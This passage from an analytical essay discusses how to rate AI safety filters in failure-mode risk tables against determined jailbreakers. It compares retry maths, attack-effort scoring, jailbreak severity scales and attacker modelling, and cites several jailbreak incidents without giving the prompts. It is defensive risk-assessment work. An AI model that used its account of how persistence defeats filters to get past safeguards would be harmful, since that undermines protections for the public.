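The score changes if detection means the filter's chance of stopping a user rather than a single request. The figures below use the retry formula, assuming independent attempts, each with a 5% miss rate. Severity and occurrence stay the same.

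| Assumed user | Chance that the filter stops every attempt | Detection rating | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 1 attempt | 95% | 1 | 27 |
| Makes up to 4 attempts | 81% | 2 | 54 |
| Makes up to 10 attempts | 60% | 4 | 108 |
| Makes up to 30 attempts | 21% | 8 | 216 |
| Makes up to 100 attempts | 0.6% | 10 | 270 |

If the assumed user makes up to 30 attempts instead of up to four, the priority number rises from 54 to 216. In Pandey and colleagues' study, a worn cable coupling that scored 54 ranked tenth, and the highest score was 216. The row passes their threshold of 100 when the user makes ten attempts, and at 100 attempts it scores the same as a model without a filter.

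The higher scores may be too pessimistic, because real attempts are not independent and operators can ban users. If one blocked attempt in five leads to a ban, a person with one account has about a 21% chance of ever succeeding, as calculated earlier. The filter and the bans would then stop 79% of such users, which brings the detection rating back to 2 and the priority number to 54.

A fair objection to the table is that persistent users are rarer than dangerous requests in general, so the occurrence rating should fall as the detection rating rises. If persistent users account for one dangerous conversation in 100, they appear in one conversation in a million, which gives an occurrence rating of 1. With a detection rating of 8, the priority number is 72, below the threshold of 100.

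However, occurrence rank 1 covers everything rarer than one in 20,000, so the row would score 72 even if persistent users were a thousand times rarer. The rank also doesn't account for the size of the service. With 100 million conversations a day, one in a million means 100 a day. Persistent users may not stay rare either, because a weak filter gives more people a reason to keep trying. The analyst therefore has to predict how well the filter will withstand repeated attempts to choose the occurrence rating, and the detection rating requires the same judgement.

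## Ways to rate a filter against an adaptive attacker

An analyst has five ways to rate a filter against people who adapt to it. The analyst can give the filter no credit against deliberate attack, put different kinds of user in separate rows, rate the effort an attack takes, rate each bypass that someone finds, or model the attacker's choices.

To compare them, we need to add some detail to the running example. The filter still has 95% static recall, and one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous. One in 100 of those dangerous conversations comes from a determined user. An outside expert with an ordinary account and public information has also found a universal jailbreak in seven hours, about as long as the UK AI Security Institute needed on the stronger of the two systems it compared.

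### No credit against deliberate attack

The simplest approach is to rate detection 10 whenever the cause is a person trying to get past the filter. If the analyst treats all dangerous conversations as deliberate, the row scores 9 × 3 × 10 = 270, the same as without a filter.

This is a reasonable choice when the harm would be extreme or when nobody capable has yet attacked the filter. It also directs effort towards controls that don't depend on recognising harmful text. With severity at 9 and detection at 10, only an occurrence of 1 brings the row below 100. To lower occurrence that far, the developer would have to restrict who can use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

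Giving a filter no credit has some theoretical support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But the proof establishes only that a bypass exists, so it would apply equally to a filter that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes ten years.

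The main objection is that very different filters get the same rating. FAR.AI's random search broke Grok 4.5 for about $58 and found nothing on Claude Fable 5, yet both models' safeguards would score 10. A manager who sees 270 both with and without the filter might remove it to avoid false positives.

A milder version withholds credit only until the filter passes a minimum test, such as the Minimal Standard for Safeguards that FAR.AI published alongside its benchmark. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), if a model fails this test, anyone can break it with publicly documented techniques that other developers already defend against. FAR.AI adds that passing does not make a model secure. Passing is therefore a sensible condition for lifting the automatic 10, but the analyst still needs other evidence to choose a better rating.

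### Separate rows for accidental, casual and determined users

An analyst can rate a filter separately for each type of user. An accidental user doesn't want dangerous material but gets it anyway, for example when a student's chemistry question draws too detailed an answer. A casual user asks out of curiosity and gives up when blocked. A determined user keeps changing the request. Static recall is a fair measure for accidental and casual users, because neither tries to get around the filter.

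Some developers' risk frameworks already separate deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. This separation still leaves casual and determined users in one group.

The table divides the 100 dangerous conversations in every million among the three causes. The numbers of accidental and casual users are assumptions, and the filter is counted as stopping none of the determined users.

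| Cause | Conversations per million | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 20 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Casual | 79 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| Determined | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90 |

The split works best for a general chatbot that receives many low-stakes harmful requests, because the analyst can keep using a quick, repeatable test for most of the traffic. The main objection is that people move between rows, for example when a casual user copies a published bypass. Logs also don't record motives, so counting everyone who rewords a blocked request as determined would include honest users whose questions the filter wrongly blocked.

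The determined row also scores only 90, below Pandey and colleagues' threshold of 100, because determined users are rare and so get an occurrence rating of 1. The 2019 FMEA handbook from AIAG and VDA, the American and German car-industry associations, reserves that rating for causes that the design has eliminated. A rare but real attacker would get at least 2, which would raise the product to at least 180. The handbook also replaces the risk priority number with a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action. A severity of 9, an occurrence of 2 and a detection of 10 get a high priority.

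### The monitoring rating in the 2019 handbook

In the same handbook's design FMEA, the detection rating measures how well tests find a fault before the product goes on sale. A content filter works while people are using the product. For controls of that kind, the handbook has a supplementary analysis called FMEA for monitoring and system response, which rates severity, frequency and monitoring instead of detection.

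The monitoring rating covers both detecting a fault and responding within the fault-handling time interval, which is the time between the fault and the harm it would cause. A car that detects a steering fault but warns the driver too late gets little credit.

The monitoring rating fits a runtime filter better than the classic rating does. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier sometimes flagged an answer only after the visible part had become harmful. A recall test can count that as a detection, but under the monitoring rating it is a failure to respond in time. Slower controls can also get credit under the monitoring rating. If a weapons project takes months, banning the user within a week may interrupt it, although the user keeps the answers they already have.

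The scale is also stricter. It uses diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that the monitor catches, and assigns 5 for coverage between 90% and 97%, 3 for coverage above 99%, and 2 for coverage above 99.9%. An analyst who treated 95% static recall as coverage would rate the filter 5, compared with 1 on Pandey and colleagues' scale. If the analyst still multiplied the ratings, the row would score 135 and need action.

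However, diagnostic coverage has the same weakness as static recall, because sensor faults don't adapt to exploit what the monitor misses. The monitoring rating therefore corrects when and how the analyst judges the filter, but the analyst still needs evidence from people who attacked it.

### Rating the effort an attack takes

Security engineers have long used such evidence to rate attacks. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has evaluators add up points for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes a simplified version among its suggested methods:

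| Factor | Points in ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult or none 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

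The Common Criteria method uses nearly the same points but divides time more finely. Both methods convert the sum into a level. Their scales run in opposite directions because one describes what the attacker needs and the other describes how feasible the attack is.

| Sum | Attack potential needed (Common Criteria) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | High |
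| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | Very low |

ISO/SAE 21434 then combines feasibility with impact to give a risk value from 1 to 5. It grades impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Organisations can choose their own rule for combining the two. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 5 when feasibility is high, 4 when medium, 3 when low and 2 when very low. If several attacks lead to the same harm, the analyst can use the most feasible one, which an informed attacker would choose.

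In the running example, the seven-hour search scores 6 for expertise and 0 for everything else. Its feasibility is therefore high, and with a severe impact the risk value is the maximum, 5. The next table shows how other evidence would change that value.

| Easiest known attack | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layman copies a public bypass in 10 minutes | 0 | High | 5 |
| An expert searches for seven hours | 6 | High | 5 |
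| An expert searches for three weeks | 10 | High | 5 |
| An expert searches for seven hours, and bans make access difficult | 16 | Medium | 4 |
| An expert searches for two months | 23 | Low | 3 |

The strongest argument for this approach is that analysts can take the inputs directly from red-teaming reports and don't have to guess how many people will attack. It also accounts for the benefit of bans and identity checks, which lengthen the attacker's search or reduce the time available for it.

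The main objection is that the time bands suit physical products better than chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's times of 10 minutes and seven hours both score 0 for elapsed time. A two-month search scores 17 points under ISO/SAE 21434 but only 7 under the Common Criteria. Once 6 points are added for an expert attacker, the same attack has low feasibility under the first standard but needs only enhanced-basic attack potential under the second. Developers could fix this by defining bands in hours for jailbreaks, but no agreed set exists.

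An attack's score also depends on whether the attacker finds it or reuses it. The seven-hour search scores 6 for the person who does it, but a layman who copies the result scores 0. Smart-card evaluators working under the Common Criteria score finding an attack separately from carrying it out, then add the two scores. For jailbreaks, it would be better to keep them separate.

A rating also requires an attack to rate. If evaluators using the Common Criteria try attacks up to a given level and none succeed, they can report that the product resisted attackers of that level. This result is a lower bound that depends on the search, like FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5.

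In 2014, Christoph Schmittner and colleagues proposed failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), which keeps the FMEA table and adds attacks to its list of causes. The analyst scores each attack from 1 to 3 on four properties. The threat score combines the attacker's motivation and capabilities. The susceptibility score combines how reachable the system is and how common its technology is. The sum of all four, from 4 to 12, stands for the probability of attack.

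FMVEA lets safety and security engineers work from one table, which is useful when the same harm could come from a fault or an attack. It is less useful for rating a filter. A public chatbot gets the highest reachability score whether or not it has a filter, and none of the other three scores measures how well the filter works. Unless the analyst adds a factor for this, the filter gets almost no credit in the result.

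### Where the ratings lead to different decisions

The three approaches to rating the row differ most in which improvements they reward. The table starts from the same evidence and changes one thing at a time. For separate rows, it gives the highest of the three scores on Pandey and colleagues' scales. In the last column, identity checks cut dangerous conversations tenfold in every group and make access hard for the expert.

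| Approach | Original evidence | Static recall rises to 99% | Expert needs two months | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic row | 27 | 27 | 27 | 9 |
| No credit | 270 | 270 | 270 | 90 |
| Separate rows | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Attack feasibility | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

With a threshold of 100, an analyst who uses the classic row or separate rows would accept the risk from the start. An analyst who gives the filter no credit would require action until the developer introduced identity checks. An analyst who uses attack feasibility would also require action at first, but would recognise progress when the filter became harder to break.

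Raising static recall from 95% to 99% improves none of the ratings. The classic row already gives the filter its best detection rating. In the other approaches, the decision depends on the row for determined users, and higher recall on a fixed test is weak evidence about them.

The most useful combination is to split the row by cause, into ordinary and determined users, and then rate the filter against determined users by how feasible an attack is. Static recall still applies to ordinary users, and a filter that an expert can break in a day no longer looks strong just because attackers are rare. Until someone has tested the filter against determined users, a sensible default is to give it no credit for stopping them.

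### Rating each known bypass

Developers also need to decide how urgently to respond once someone finds a bypass. Two recent scales address this, but both cover only cyber misuse, so neither would apply to the weapons instructions in the running example.

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after the suspension of Claude Fable 5. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar framework, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is accepting comments on it until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

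| | Anthropic's CJS scale | The Forum's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain; breadth of that gain | Capability gain; capability scope |
| How easily it becomes a real attack | Ease of weaponisation; discoverability | Ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Rule for combining scores | Add all four and convert the sum to a level | Add a severity score and a likelihood score |
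| Result | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |
| Special rule | Judgement can raise the level but not lower it | Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling |

Capability gain measures how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond tools already available. On Anthropic's scale, a bypass that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. A bypass also scores lower if it produces many wrong answers that only an expert could sort out, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Breadth, or scope, measures how many different tasks the bypass works on. The Forum's draft gives the top scope score to a bypass that works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

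The other two factors concern effort. The Forum's draft scores ease of deployment from 0, for a bypass that needs constant expert steering, to 3, for one that lets a novice automate an attack. For discoverability, Anthropic gives the full score to a public technique and zero to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, so a leak can quickly raise the level.

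Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples of ratings on the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a standard database attack from common tutorials gets CJS-0. In a hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been a large capability gain in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it gets CJS-0 today because every scanner can find it.

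Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last, so it has a better basis for adding scores than classic FMEA has for multiplying them. If each extra point multiplied the danger by about the same amount, adding points would amount to multiplying the underlying quantities. But Anthropic has not shown that a point for breadth and a point for discoverability multiply the danger by similar amounts.

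These scales are most useful for triage. A developer with 30 reported bypasses can decide which to fix first and describe them to a government in terms both sides understand. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming a bypass in the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cause devastating damage to a power grid.

Both scales have the same main limitation: they rate only bypasses that someone has already found. The "likelihood" score in the Forum's draft refers to how easily people could find and use a known bypass, not to the chance that an unknown one exists. The scales therefore can't distinguish a filter that nobody has attacked from one that has withstood months of expert testing, since neither has any rated bypasses. The record of known bypasses is also incomplete. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that they have needed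 personal contacts at AI companies to draw attention to their findings, and most researchers don't have such contacts.

Capability gain can also be hard to agree on. Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5 would score zero if weaker models could do everything it unlocked, as Anthropic maintains. Officials who believed it unlocked dangerous abilities would have scored it much higher, so using the scale would have left the two sides arguing over its first factor.

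A bypass is rated against the attacker's alternatives, which Tom's Hardware notes include language models with fewer safeguards. If one company released a powerful model with weak safeguards, bypasses of every comparable model would be rated less severe. This is correct for a single bypass, since the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But each company could then cite the others' models as a reason not to fix its own.

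Resilient Cyber raises a different objection, based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations used these scores to decide what to repair first, but a basic score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-driven repair deadlines with a decision procedure that includes these factors. A jailbreak score needs similar context, because the same bypass is far more dangerous in a model that controls live infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot.

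Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests that an existing project at OWASP, a software security non-profit, could run it instead. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern about independence is reasonable. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members.

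Other scales measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works on + 0.30 × average quality of the answers).

A bypass scores 6.95 if it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gives answers of 80% quality. The formula doesn't include capability gain, so a bypass that drew complete but freely available information from every model could score close to 10, while Anthropic would rate it CJS-0. Analysts therefore need to check what each scale counts before comparing scores.

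### Modelling the attacker's choices

The most ambitious approach is to calculate how often people will attack instead of assuming it. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out adversarial risk analysis, a method for doing this, in 2009. As in Cox's proposal, the defender predicts how the attacker would respond to each possible defence. Since the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims, costs and beliefs, the defender represents them as probability distributions.

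For a defence *d* and an attacker's option *a*,

*P*(*a* | *d*) = the probability that *a* is the attacker's best option when the defence is *d*.

An analyst can estimate this by simulating many possible attackers and counting how often each option comes out best. If *L*(*a*, *d*) is the loss when the attacker chooses *a*, then

expected loss from *d* = the sum of *P*(*a* | *d*) × *L*(*a*, *d*) over all the attacker's options.

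The defender chooses the defence with the smallest expected loss. Unlike standard game theory, this method doesn't assume that each side knows the other's aims.

In a simple example, 1,000 potential attackers value a working bypass at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $20,000. The developer can choose a filter that costs $1,000 to break or one that costs $10,000. In one version, attackers have no alternative, while in the other they can break a different company's model for $300 and get help that is 80% as valuable. Everyone knows the costs and picks the most profitable option.

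| Other model available? | Cost to break this filter | Attack this model | Attack the other model | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | $1,000 | 950 | – | 50 |
| No | $10,000 | 500 | – | 500 |
| Yes | $1,000 | 825 | 156 | 19 |
| Yes | $10,000 | 0 | 981 | 19 |

If harm is proportional to the quality of the help, the stronger filter prevents 47% of the harm when attackers have no alternative. When they have one, the filter stops every attack on this model but reduces total harm by only 17%, because nearly all attackers go elsewhere. An occurrence rating based on the developer's own logs would fall to its minimum and make the filter look almost perfect.

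This approach is best for choosing between expensive defences, particularly when a defence might cause attackers to switch targets. It can also show whether money would be better spent on faster bans than on a better filter.

The main objection is that the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured. If the other model's help were 50% as valuable instead of 80%, the stronger filter would reduce total harm by 47%, not 17%. Real attackers also misjudge what an attack will take, and some care more about notoriety than profit. An analyst should therefore vary the assumptions and trust only conclusions that hold across them. In this example, the stronger filter is better under both assumptions about the other model, but whether it is worth deploying could depend on which is right.

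### What to record beside a rating

Any of these ratings can become wrong without an obvious sign, so the analyst should record the evidence behind it. An entry for the running example might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model and filter, thresholds, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
| Other safeguards | Account bans switched off during the test |
| Testers | One outside expert with an ordinary account and public information |
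| Effort | One search of seven hours, with its query count and cost; no failed searches |
| Standard of success | Useful answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in the domain |
| Date and outcome | Date of the test; one universal jailbreak, not yet fixed |

The record should also include any failed searches and what the testers were paid.

The analyst should also list the events that cancel the rating:

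- The developer retrains the filter or changes its thresholds.
- The developer puts a new model behind the same filter, or gives the existing model new tools.
- Someone reports or publishes a bypass.
- A new tool automates work that the testers did by hand.
- The developer changes who can open an account or how quickly it bans people.

A retrained filter needs a new rating, even if the developer meant the change to strengthen it. Even if the filter hasn't changed, a CJS level or a model of attackers' choices may be out of date if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

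A release-day rating of Claude Fable 5's filter would have lasted two days, until Amazon told officials about its bypass. A revised rating would have expired when the model returned with a retrained classifier. Someone therefore has to be responsible for watching for these events and, after each one, giving the filter no credit for stopping determined users until new testing is complete.
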